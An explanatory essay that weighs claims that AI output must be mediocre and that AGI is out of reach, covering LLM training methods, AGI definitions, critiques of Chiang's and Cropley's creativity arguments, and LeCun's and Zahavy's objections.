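# Is AI output bound to be mediocre, and is AGI out of reach? The claims and the evidence

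## What the claims say and how generative models work

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces text, images, music, video or computer code on request. Most of the argument about its limits concerns large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to be useful. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Critics make two claims about these models. The first is that their output is average and always will be. The second is that the methods behind them will never lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks.

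### Four claims

The two complaints contain four separate claims:

- Typical AI output today is mediocre.
- Generative models have a quality ceiling, a level they cannot exceed however people use or enlarge them.
- Current methods cannot reach AGI.
- No machine will ever reach AGI.

Writers easily slip from one of the four claims to another. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* cites a remark by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, that "pure scaling" will not produce AGI, and within a few lines concludes that AGI is probably out of reach for "these dumb bots". As stated, though, only one of the claims entails another: if no machine can reach AGI, current methods cannot either.

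Typical output can be mediocre even when better output is possible. Most photographs are dull snapshots, but that doesn't mean photography can't produce better work. Likewise, a chatbot's flat emails don't show how well the same model could write at its best.

The quality of AI output can have a ceiling even if AGI is within reach. For example, a system could outperform accountants, programmers and solicitors at their jobs but never write a novel that is better than competent. It would have a ceiling in fiction but still qualify as AGI under a definition that counts only paid work.

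Another possibility is that current methods will fall short of AGI but some other kind of machine will reach it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, holds roughly this view. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January he granted that today's systems pass the bar exam and write code, but objected that they "don't really deal with the real world". He had left Meta to found a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which suggests he doesn't think the goal is beyond all machines.

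Finally, AGI could be impossible for any machine even if typical AI output is excellent. If general intelligence requires consciousness and no machine can be conscious, then AGI is impossible, but that would not make a machine's proofs less valid or its translations worse.

### How developers make a model

In pretraining, the first stage, developers split text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numerical weights inside the network) to reduce the error. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0. Over many examples,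 the total error is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. The model therefore learns a range of possible continuations for each context, not one average text.

Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) puts the training data for its model Claude Opus 5 at more than ten trillion tokens of text. Not all training data is written by people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists synthetic data from other models among the sources.

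A model fresh from pretraining continues documents, so it may well continue a question with more questions. To get answers, developers train it on requests paired with good responses, a step called instruction tuning. Preference tuning follows, in which human raters, or models standing in for them, choose between answers. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes the best-known experiment, by Ouyang and colleagues on GPT-3. About 40 people, mostly English speakers, ranked answers, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. The language model then wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to favour the kind of answer that scored well. Raters preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. For the largest models, this step took less than 2% of the computation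 used for pretraining. Much of how a chatbot sounds comes from this small last part of its training, and so from the tastes of whoever ranked the answers.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the rater with an automatic test. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this as replacing the learned reward model with a deterministic, rule-based verifier. The verifier might compare a final answer with the known solution or run code to see whether it works. Türkoğlu cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model whose developers rewarded correct answers in the proper format and skipped the usual stage of imitating example responses. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Because the reward depends on getting the answer right, this stage does not train the model to write solutions the way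 people usually do. Some tasks, such as writing a good short story, have no reliable test, and DeepSeek's researchers named extending the method to such tasks as an open problem.

Anyone with access to a model's weights, or to a developer's training service, can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a chosen body of material, such as one author's books. Fine-tuning needs much less data than pretraining, and the choice of data can matter more than the amount. In one experiment that Türkoğlu recounts, fine-tuning on 9,000 conversations gave better results on chatbot tests than using 450,000 examples from a public collection of instructions.

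### How a model produces an answer

A trained model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the lengthened text. Because the choice is random, the same request can give different answers.

Temperature is a setting for how often the draw falls on less probable tokens. If $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$, then at temperature $T$ the software draws with probability

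$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, these become about 78%, 20% and 2%. At a temperature of 2, they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the software always picks the most likely token. A high temperature makes unusual words more frequent, whether or not they are good.

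Temperature is no longer the user's main control for some leading models, though older discussions of AI writing often treat it that way. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, developers choose one of five levels of reasoning effort, from "low" to "max", according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation. More effort generally means more intermediate reasoning before the answer.

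Models also work as agents, which Anthropic (2026) explains as taking actions, such as writing and running code or using websites, instead of only answering questions. The model writes a command, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text from which the model predicts its next tokens. This loop lets an agent that writes a faulty program run it, receive the error message and try again, which isn't possible in a single pass of text prediction.

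### Which output, and good in what way

"AI output" can refer to a model's average answer, its best or its worst, and these may differ greatly in quality. Suppose a model finds a valid proof once in a hundred independent attempts. Its average attempt is worthless, but 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of including at least one valid proof. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formally written proof, can pick it out without anyone reading the attempts. If the model wrote good poems at the same rate, 300 attempts would be just as likely to include one, but somebody would have to read them all to find it.

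When people must rely on a model's work, its bad answers matter more than its good ones. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu on why the industry still disagrees about AGI, reports that GPT-6 can work alone for about 12 hours if succeeding half the time is enough, but for only 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time.

Correctness and craft are separate too. A proof can be valid and ugly, and a moving story can get its history wrong. Developers train models for the two qualities differently, because a test can verify a correct answer, whereas judging craft has so far depended mostly on somebody's preference. A preferred answer isn't necessarily true. Türkoğlu describes work by Zheng and colleagues in which training on selected conversations raised a model's conversation scores, as judged by GPT-4, but barely changed its score on a knowledge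 test. Evidence about a model's proofs is therefore only indirect evidence about its novels, and a reader's opinion of its prose is little guide to its mathematical ability.

### What "current methods" covers

The claim that current methods cannot reach AGI can be read as covering only text prediction, in which larger networks are trained on more text to better predict the next token, or as covering everything that laboratories now do, including reinforcement learning, tools and the software around the model. Fortune (2025) treated the two readings as one. LeCun had said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI, and the article supported this with a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which over three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey's phrase covers much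 more than LeCun's. Roitblat (2025) makes a still broader claim, ruling out "current and foreseeable" generative models and arguing that people must supply them with well-structured problems, an architecture and training data.

Whether an AI system's success refutes a critic's claim depends on how the claim is read. When the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, leaked in 2026, Marcus pointed to a central file of 3,167 lines, full of conventional if-then rules. He argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the product was not a pure LLM and owed its success to the mixture. In a post on X, he restated his much-quoted 2022 essay on deep learning as an argument about pure scaling, and denied that it concerned AI's upper limits. On his terms, an AGI built from a language model, a code interpreter and a proof checker would not refute his claim, though a defender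 of LLMs would count it as a success for current methods.

The leaked file shows that Claude Code contains hand-written rules, but not that they explain the gain, since Marcus offers no comparison in which the model stayed fixed and the software changed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports such a comparison for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI explores unfamiliar environments without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with the test organizers' standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next but added no rules of the kind Marcus has in mind.

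The narrow form of the claim may well be true, but it describes none of the leading products of 2026. In its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI attributes the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. The broad form does make a forecast about real systems, but if "current methods" includes each new technique as soon as a laboratory adopts it, no failure could ever count against the optimists.

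### What would count as AGI

In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reported that he had already told a podcaster this in March. AGI Society observed that neither man had specified a definition or a test.

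Published definitions of AGI differ in what they measure. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is economic, and whether a system meets it depends heavily on how one interprets "most" and "valuable". Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation, objected in an interview for Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as valuable work depends on wages, institutions and what a society chooses to reward.

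In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They adapt tests that psychologists use on people and divide cognition into ten abilities, each weighted 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, in 2025, scored 57%, with a severe deficit in storing long-term memories. AGI requires 100%, so excelling at nine abilities cannot make up for lacking the tenth. A system could therefore meet OpenAI's standard and fail this one, if employers found ways to work around its poor memory.

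A third approach defines AGI by breadth alone. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that this reasoning treats generality and skill as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, whereas the first LLMs were general but barely articulate. By this definition, the claim that current methods cannot reach AGI was already false before most people began to debate it.

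In July 2026, Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, said on X that AI had already passed AGI in the common-sense meaning of the term. LeCun (2026) replied on July 4 that the "G in AGI is nonsense." He said there were still no fully self-driving cars, and certainly none that could learn to drive in a few hours of practice, as a teenager does. He added that there were no household robots that could do what a ten-year-old does when first asked, and no robots nearly as smart as a house cat.

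Both men could have their facts right. The examples of cars and household robots count against AGI if the term covers physical skill, but much less under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, whose ten abilities are all cognitive. LeCun's point about the teenager is harder to dismiss, because it concerns how fast a system learns and retains something new, and GPT-5 scored worst on memory. In his last sentence, he makes a different kind of objection. As The Decoder reported, LeCun holds that human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to us. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, calls AGI a flawed concept for describing the future of AI. Someone who believes this can deny that machines have reached human level, but he can hardly say that they fall short of a general intelligence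 he thinks people lack too.

The two sides also rely on different evidence. Those who say a model has passed point to the wide range of things it usually does well, while those who disagree look for what it cannot do at all. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales took LeCun's side in September, telling Information Age he would eat his hat if Astra could do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can. By that standard, one persistent failure is enough to deny that a system is AGI. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* presents scholars' reply that nobody judges people this way, since we credit individual humans with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than LLMs already provide.

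## The argument that predicting likely words limits creativity

People who argue for a quality ceiling usually start from how developers train language models. They say that a system trained to predict the next word of existing writing can only return what is typical of that writing. Ted Chiang, the science-fiction author whose novella became the film *Arrival*, has made the best-known informal version of the argument. In 2025 David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, expressed the idea as a formula and concluded that an LLM can never score above 0.25 for creativity on a scale from zero to one.

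### The average of everything

Chiang compared ChatGPT to "a blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web" in a February 2023 New Yorker essay, which Pixel Envy's *Large Language Models Are Blurry JPEGs of the Web* excerpts. A JPEG saves space by discarding some of a picture's detail, and the software that opens it approximates what is missing. Chiang thought ChatGPT did much the same with the web, but that readers don't notice the blur because its approximations are fluent sentences.

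Chiang discussed fiction in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (August 2024). Someone who asks a model for a story leaves most of the choices to the model, and Chiang wrote that models "take an average of the choices that other writers have made" (quoted in Still Water's *Why your AI outputs feel “average”*). In Programmable Mutter's *Even if AI makes art, it may be bad for culture*, the political scientist Henry Farrell summarized Chiang's view as being that this averaging leads to the "least interesting choices possible", and that the model's only alternative is to mimic a particular style. Ghafouri (2025) makes a similar claim in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, describing an architecture "designed to reduce variance and converge on the statistical mean".

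Sampling picks one token at each step, so it does not literally average the candidates. The average throw of a fair die is 3.5, but every throw shows a whole number. The pseudonymous writer Gwern made this point against Chiang in a comment that users of the forum Tildes discussed under the heading *Why AI isn't going to make art*. There is no letter halfway between "a" and "b", he wrote, so sampling has to pick one or the other. *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), on the blog Computational Complexity, compares a language model to orange juice concentrate instead of a JPEG. Training removes the randomness from human writing, as a factory removes water from juice, and sampling puts randomness back. The result is another text of the kind that people might have written, rather than a blend of all their texts.

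Still Water defends Chiang by arguing that a model combines the words of a prompt through a weighted sum of vectors, which is mathematically an average. Models do compute such sums many times, but they average the numbers that represent the prompt, not the possible answers. Similarly, a camera sensor averages the light that falls on each pixel, but that doesn't make a photograph an average of other photographs. Still Water also concedes that the results, such as working games and romantic comedies based on the periodic table, can seem well above average.

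A looser version of the complaint is that models favour the typical, and much chatbot prose does. Gwern noticed this but blamed it on preference tuning. He described the output of models fresh from pretraining as often "wacky, bizarre, hilarious, or unexpected". If he is right, the blandness comes from a stage of training that developers could change, and it is little evidence that next-word prediction itself limits creativity.

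### The choices that a short prompt leaves open

Chiang's other argument, which doesn't depend on averaging, is that art results from making a lot of choices. In the passage that Willison quotes, he estimated that a 10,000-word story takes about 10,000 choices, whereas a 100-word prompt contains about 100, so the model must supply about 99% of them. In an extract posted to MetaFilter by HearHere (2024), in *in interaction with others[ ]we bring meaning into the world*, Chiang says that the countless small choices made during the writing matter as much as the few large ones made at the start. By his argument, then, a writer can't keep the important 1% and delegate the rest.

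He later restated the argument in terms of interface design in an interview with Erickson (2025), *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*. He argued that a good interface offers as many degrees of freedom as the thing it controls, so a pilot's yoke has to move in more ways than a steering wheel. Photoshop gives an artist fine control over an image, but a short text prompt doesn't.

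Chiang is right that a hundred-word prompt cannot determine a ten-thousand-word story, but this only shows who made the choices. A publisher who commissions a novel with a one-page brief also leaves nearly every choice to the author, and the book may still be a masterpiece. To show that the machine's story must be poor, Chiang needs a separate reason to think that the machine chooses badly, and the reason he gave was averaging.

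Henry Oliver, who writes the literary newsletter The Common Reader, objected that users can vary their prompts and try again. Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, agreed that AI was not yet writing good poetry, but regarded this as a mystery that the nature of the technology doesn't resolve. Trying again adds few choices, however. Picking the best of 1,000 drafts takes a lot of reading but conveys only about as much information as ten yes-or-no answers, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024. Selection could therefore improve a story a lot while adding almost nothing to the user's share in writing it.

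Chiang did concede, in a remark quoted in Pixel Envy's *A.I. and Art*, that somebody who entered 100,000 words of prompts to get a 100,000-word novel could perhaps deserve to be called its author. He doubted that companies such as OpenAI wanted to build such a program, because they sell the promise of getting far more out than one puts in. A year later, in *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), he told Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities that he didn't know what a technology that gave writers more control over sentences would look like.

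Part of Chiang's case is about the origin of a work rather than its quality. He asked Erickson's audience to imagine a machine that makes a new, moving image whenever someone presses a button. Even if no measurable property separated its images from museum paintings, he said, people could not respond to them as they do to Picasso's *Guernica*, because the value of art depends partly on knowing where it came from. Meng, a student journalist who heard him speak at Columbia University in April 2026, reports that he still holds this view. The position is coherent, but because no text, however good, could count against it, it can't show that AI writing must be worse on the page.

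### Cropley's derivation

Cropley's paper, *"The Cat Sat on the …?" Why Generative AI Has Limited Creativity*, appeared in the Journal of Creative Behaviour in November 2025. It evaluates creative products and leaves aside the personalities and working conditions behind them. It starts from psychologists' standard definition of a creative idea as one that is both original and effective. *Creative Priming* (2026) credits this definition to Runco and Jaeger.

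Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, gives the fullest account of the argument, and Ukv, a commenter on Hacker News, reconstructed it step by step:

1. Score effectiveness ($E$) and novelty ($N$) from zero to one, and multiply them to get creativity: $C = E \times N$. A useful cliché scores close to zero, and so does a wild idea that doesn't work.
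2. Treat a probable word as an effective one. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" is the likeliest continuation and fits well, but it is also the least novel. "Red wrench" would be novel and make no sense.
3. Because novelty falls as effectiveness rises, set novelty equal to one minus effectiveness: $N = 1 - E$.
4. Substitute this into the first equation: $C = E(1 - E)$.

The slope of this curve is $1 - 2E$, which is zero when $E = 0.5$, so creativity peaks there at $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. A word with an effectiveness of 0.9 or 0.1 scores only 0.09.

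Cropley interprets the 0.25 limit using the Four C model, which sorts creativity into levels. Mini-c is personal insight, such as a pupil's own interpretation of a poem. Little-c is the everyday creativity of amateurs, Pro-c is that of professionals, and Big-C is the legendary kind. According to Dolan, Cropley compared the limit with data on human performance and placed it on the boundary between little-c and Pro-c. To support this, he cited studies in which AI-generated stories and solutions ranked between the 40th and 50th percentiles of human work. In a statement from the University of South Australia (2025), he said that a skilled writer or artist can occasionally produce something truly original and effective, but "An LLM never will."

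The step from 0.25 to a level of creativity is weak. The four Cs are descriptions without numbers, so the algebra can't determine where 0.25 belongs among them. Dividing the scale into four equal bands would put 0.25 between mini-c and little-c, one level lower than Cropley puts it.

He also describes the limit in two ways. The abstract of his preprint, *The Cat Sat on the xxx?*, places it at the boundary between amateur and professional creativity, while the university's statement places it at "the level of an average human". These are different levels, because the best amateurs are much better than average. The percentile studies don't help to choose between them, because they record how models ranked in particular tests, not the best a model could ever do.

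### One minus effectiveness

Published reactions mostly ignored the algebra. The people quoted in Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?*, who work in marketing, publishing, consulting and similar businesses, argued instead about what creativity is. Alesha Brown, who runs a publishing company, said that AI lacks the lived experience and personal risk behind human work, but added that this was no "ironclad mathematical proof" of a limit. Gor Gasparyan, the head of a digital agency, said that models find connections his staff consider new 80% of the time. He thought that Cropley's definition undervalues novelty, although novelty makes up half of it. Iliya Rybchin, a consultant, called the ceiling a maths error, but he argued from the idea that creativity is recombination and that whoever has the most material to recombine wins.

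Ukv's comment addresses the derivation itself. Even if novelty tends to fall as effectiveness rises, it doesn't follow that one equals one minus the other. The difference matters because many other rules also make novelty fall from one to zero as effectiveness rises from zero to one, and each gives its own ceiling:

| Assumed rule for novelty | Effectiveness at the peak | Highest possible creativity |
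|---|---:|---:|
| $N = (1 - E)^2$ | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| $N = 1 - E$ (Cropley) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| $N = 1 - E^2$ | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| $N = 1 - E^{10}$ | 0.79 | 0.72 |

The ceiling can be almost any number between zero and one, depending on the rule chosen. As Ukv observed, this would matter little if the units were arbitrary, but Cropley places 0.25 on a scale of human ability. Dolan lists the straight-line rule among the theory's limitations, as a simplification of more complex ideas from information theory. This understates the problem, because the 0.25 figure comes entirely from that rule.

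There is some trade-off between originality and usefulness. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports ratings of answers to the Alternative Uses Test, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. Among the baseline answers, originality and utility had a correlation of −0.49, so differences in utility account for only about a quarter of the variation in originality. If novelty were exactly one minus effectiveness, the correlation would be −1. Noise in the ratings probably weakens the measured correlation, but the result leaves plenty of room for answers that are both original and useful.

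*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) measures novelty and appropriateness separately, since neither can be calculated from the other. Its test gives a model a cue word and collects nouns in response. Novelty depends on how far apart the nouns are in meaning, and appropriateness on how close they are to the cue. Basic models had high novelty and the lowest appropriateness, whereas more advanced models balanced the two.

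The same rule would also cap people's scores. Departing from established solutions makes failure more likely for human writers too, and if their novelty also equalled one minus their effectiveness, Shakespeare could not score above 0.25. People score higher in Cropley's account because he applies the restriction only to machines and lets people combine extreme novelty with extreme effectiveness. Yet he says that he is scoring the product, so the same sentence would have to get the same score whether a person or a model wrote it. With ordinary random sampling, a model gives every possible token at least some small probability, so it could in principle produce any text that a person could type. It may be hopelessly unlikely to produce the best human texts, but that would be a limit on how often it writes well, which $E(1 - E)$ doesn't measure.

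Cropley says that expert-level creativity would require a new architecture whose ideas are "not tied to past statistical patterns". But his equation contains no term for training data, model size or architecture, so it gives GPT-2 and GPT-6 the same maximum creativity. It would also give that maximum to the new architecture if it assigned probabilities to its possible outputs.

### Why a likely word isn't necessarily a good one

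The second step of the derivation, which treats probable words as effective, also has problems. Suppose that ten different words would each complete a sentence perfectly, and a model gives each of them a probability of 10%. If effectiveness is the same as probability, each word has an effectiveness of only 0.1. A word can also be probable but wrong. For example, a poorly trained model might give Sydney the highest probability as the capital of Australia. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can also make a model likely to produce a word that people seldom wrote in that context.

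Novelty has a similar problem. Cropley's formula compares each word only with the model's own predictions, but a word can be predictable to a model and new to its reader. *Creative Priming* draws on the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to whoever has them and ideas that are new in human history. It measures a response's originality by its distance from a chosen set of other responses, and scores quality separately.

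A text can also be surprising as a whole when none of its words is. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* gives the standard formula, in which the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Take a passage of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. No single token is more surprising than the result of a coin toss. The probability of the whole passage is

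$$0.5^{1000} \approx 10^{-301}$$

Cropley's rule gives each of these tokens the maximum score of 0.25. But if the whole passage is scored as one unit, its effectiveness is about $10^{-301}$, its novelty is almost exactly one, and its creativity is therefore practically zero. The score depends on whether the rule is applied to tokens or passages, and the theory does not specify which.

The example shows that likely words can add up to an unfamiliar text, since a story can reach an unexpected place by steps that each seem natural. It doesn't show that the passage is any good. A dull email of 1,000 tokens is also extremely improbable as a whole, and *Ideas for benchmarking LLM creativity* points out that random text is unpredictable too. Any particular sequence of 1,000 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would be far less probable than the email, at one in $10^{5000}$.

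*Calibrated Surprise* (2026) proposes a different formula, in which originality and fit can rise together. It defines creative quality as mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$$

Here $X$ stands for the writer's choices and $Y$ for the constraints of the work, such as its plot and characters. $H(X)$ measures how uncertain the choices are in general, and $H(X|Y)$ measures how uncertain they remain once the constraints are known. The score is high when a choice is hard to guess in general but nearly inevitable in this work. A word with a probability of 0.001 in fiction generally and 0.5 at this point in the story contributes $\log_2(0.5/0.001)$, or about nine bits. A filler word equally likely in any story contributes nothing.

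In a small test, the formula ranked a high-quality literary passage in Chinese or English above a deliberately degraded version in all 20 pairs. Spotting deliberate damage is much easier than ranking two good stories, so this is weak evidence that the formula measures artistic quality. But it does show that describing creativity mathematically doesn't by itself imply a limit on it.

### What remains true of unaided sampling

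Dolan notes that Cropley's analysis assumes either greedy decoding (a temperature of zero) or simple sampling. It leaves out many ways of prompting and editing by people. Within those limits, part of Cropley's argument holds. Greedy decoding normally gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, and at each step it picks the continuation to which the model assigns the highest probability. Raising the temperature makes answers more varied, but Neuroscience News reports a study in which they soon became gibberish.

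Farrell makes a related point, drawing on the musician Brian Eno's argument that art needs to go "slightly wrong" in ways that somebody can notice and build on. In 2024, Farrell provisionally judged that language models' errors tend to be repetitive and seldom suggest new possibilities.

Better instructions can make a model's output more creative in ways that adjusting the temperature can't. Sandle describes research in Scientific Reports in which telling models to consider the origins and structure of words led to more unexpected associations and higher creativity scores. A prompt like this changes which words are likely, so the model can say something unusual without picking improbable words.

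Unaided sampling also lacks selection. James Lei, the head of a legal technology company, told Live Science that creativity is "generation plus selection against a purpose". Simple sampling generates a draft and stops, without comparing drafts to find the best one. No proof checker can judge a short story, so a person with good taste has to choose, or developers have to train a model that can judge stories well enough.

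## The arguments that today's methods cannot reach AGI, or that no machine can

Even a proof that AI's prose cannot exceed a certain quality would not show that AGI is out of reach, so critics who believe it is need other arguments. Most of these arguments concern today's methods and do not rule out other kinds of machine. A few scholars claim to have shown that no machine can reach AGI, or at least none that learns from data.

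### LeCun's child and the chatbot

LeCun illustrates his case with a calculation, which the Chinese technology site IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported on November 30. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which he says is nearly all the text publicly available online. Each token takes about three bytes to store, so the text amounts to

$$(20\text{ to }30) \times 10^{12} \times 3 = (60\text{ to }90) \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes}$$

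or 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^{6} \approx 115 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes}$$

The largest models train on text that would take a person thousands of years to read, but a small child has taken in about as much data through the eyes. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

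LeCun's earlier figures favoured the child much more. In the 2024 interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he put the optic nerve at 20 megabytes a second and the child's total at $10^{15}$ bytes, fifty times the $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes of a model's text. His more recent totals are roughly equal, but his conclusion is the same, so it can't depend much on them.

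LeCun accepts that language models are good at programming and mathematics, so an AI-written program or proof is not evidence against his position. According to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said in Seoul in October 2026 that predicting the next word works very well in those fields, where sequences are predictable, but that most information in the real world is much harder to predict. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reported him saying in Paris in July that LLMs are "completely useless, essentially" on real signals such as video or industrial sensor data. He has also corrected people who quote him as calling LLMs a dead end. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he explained that he meant a dead end for anyone who wants human-level AI, and that LLMs are "certainly a useful tool".

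### What a count of bytes leaves out

Bytes measure how much space data takes up, which can be very different from how much anyone could learn from it. A security camera recording an empty car park at 2 megabytes a second would collect 100 terabytes in about 19 months, nearly all of it repetition. Much of what a child sees is repetitive too.

Text can be far more concentrated than visual experience. Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, fit on a few lines. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that it took humanity tens of thousands of years to get from images on the retina to those equations. Russell was criticizing deep learning, in which he had seen nothing like that gradual formation of concepts. But the same history also shows how much a learner gains from reading, since no child could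 work out the equations from even forty years of watching the world.

People blind from birth receive almost none of LeCun's 115 terabytes, yet they grow up as intelligent as anyone else, so large amounts of visual data can't be necessary for human intelligence. This doesn't show that training on text alone is enough, because blind children also touch things, hear them and move among them.

If the child and the model have received about the same amount of data, the amount can't explain why the child understands spilled milk better. The explanation must be the kind of data or the way the learner uses it. Looking only at language lets us compare them on similar material. A child spoken to at 150 words a minute during every waking hour would hear about 144 million words by the age of four, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 20 trillion tokens in LeCun's example. Real children hear much less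 and still learn to talk. This supports LeCun's view that current models lack something important, but the missing part could be a more efficient way of learning rather than more pictures.

His conclusion also applies only to text, and many leading models train on images as well. Adding video would give a model much of the visual data in his comparison, but it might still not teach the model to act. According to the chapter on robotics and embodied AI in a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), an agent that only observes, whether through text or video, typically learns which things go together, while acting lets an agent test what causes what. By this argument, a model could watch many hours of cookery programmes without learning how hard to press on a knife.

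Today's models already get practice, as distinct from watching, though mostly in software. A coding agent that runs its own programs tests cause and effect in the way the AAAI chapter describes. Such practice is fast and takes few resources in code and mathematics, which are also the fields where LeCun considers LLMs strong. For physical skills, developers need robots or realistic simulators. The AAAI chapter leaves open whether simulators can be good enough to replace real-world training entirely, but it identifies "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building embodied agents that perform at a human level.

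### The world-model programme

LeCun's remedy is a world model, an internal model of how an environment behaves. A system can use it to predict the results of its actions before choosing one. For example, a robot about to pull a tablecloth could predict what would happen to the glasses on it. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports $1.03 billion in funding for his company, AMI Labs.

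The company's approach builds on the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A video generator is trained to predict every pixel of what comes next, including unpredictable details such as the exact flutter of each leaf on a tree. In JEPA, a network called an encoder turns a stretch of video into a list of numbers that summarizes it. A second network predicts the summary of a hidden or future stretch, and training reduces the difference between this prediction and the encoder's actual summary. The summary can leave out the fluttering leaves and keep an approaching car. But if the encoder gave every video the same summary, the predictions would be perfectly accurate and useless, so developers have to add some safeguard against this.

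Pascale Fung of AMI Labs argued at a machine-learning conference in July that this design has a structural advantage over world models that generate images, according to 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* (2026). In late May, researchers close to LeCun published preprints that, as Tech Times reported, included a proof supporting JEPA's training target but also showed that current models remain brittle.

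In the Davos debate transcribed in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, LeCun also forecast a new paradigm for AI architectures within three to five years. He said LLMs lacked an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and complex planning. The claim about reasoning is hard to reconcile with his later praise for their mathematics. The lack of physical understanding is central to his argument, though it matters less for definitions of AGI that leave out physical skill.

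### Zahavy on the leap to new principles

Tom Zahavy, who worked on Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system AlphaProof, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that current language models could not have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, even with the knowledge available to Einstein.

Zahavy uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. A doctor who knows that measles causes a rash uses deduction when she warns a measles patient to expect one. She uses induction when she learns from hundreds of patients that measles causes the rash, and abduction when she sees a rash and suspects measles. Abduction means inferring a cause, or sometimes a new rule, to explain a surprising observation. Zahavy thinks LLMs have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for the abductive "jump" to new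 principles.

When Einstein began this work in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity predicted observations well. The one known anomaly was a slight shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learned only by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct. Einstein instead imagined that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and that a physicist in an accelerating lift in deep space would see dropped objects fall as they do on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, which physicists call the equivalence principle. Zahavy argues that Einstein drew on the bodily experience of weight and falling, and that a language model has only descriptions of that experience.

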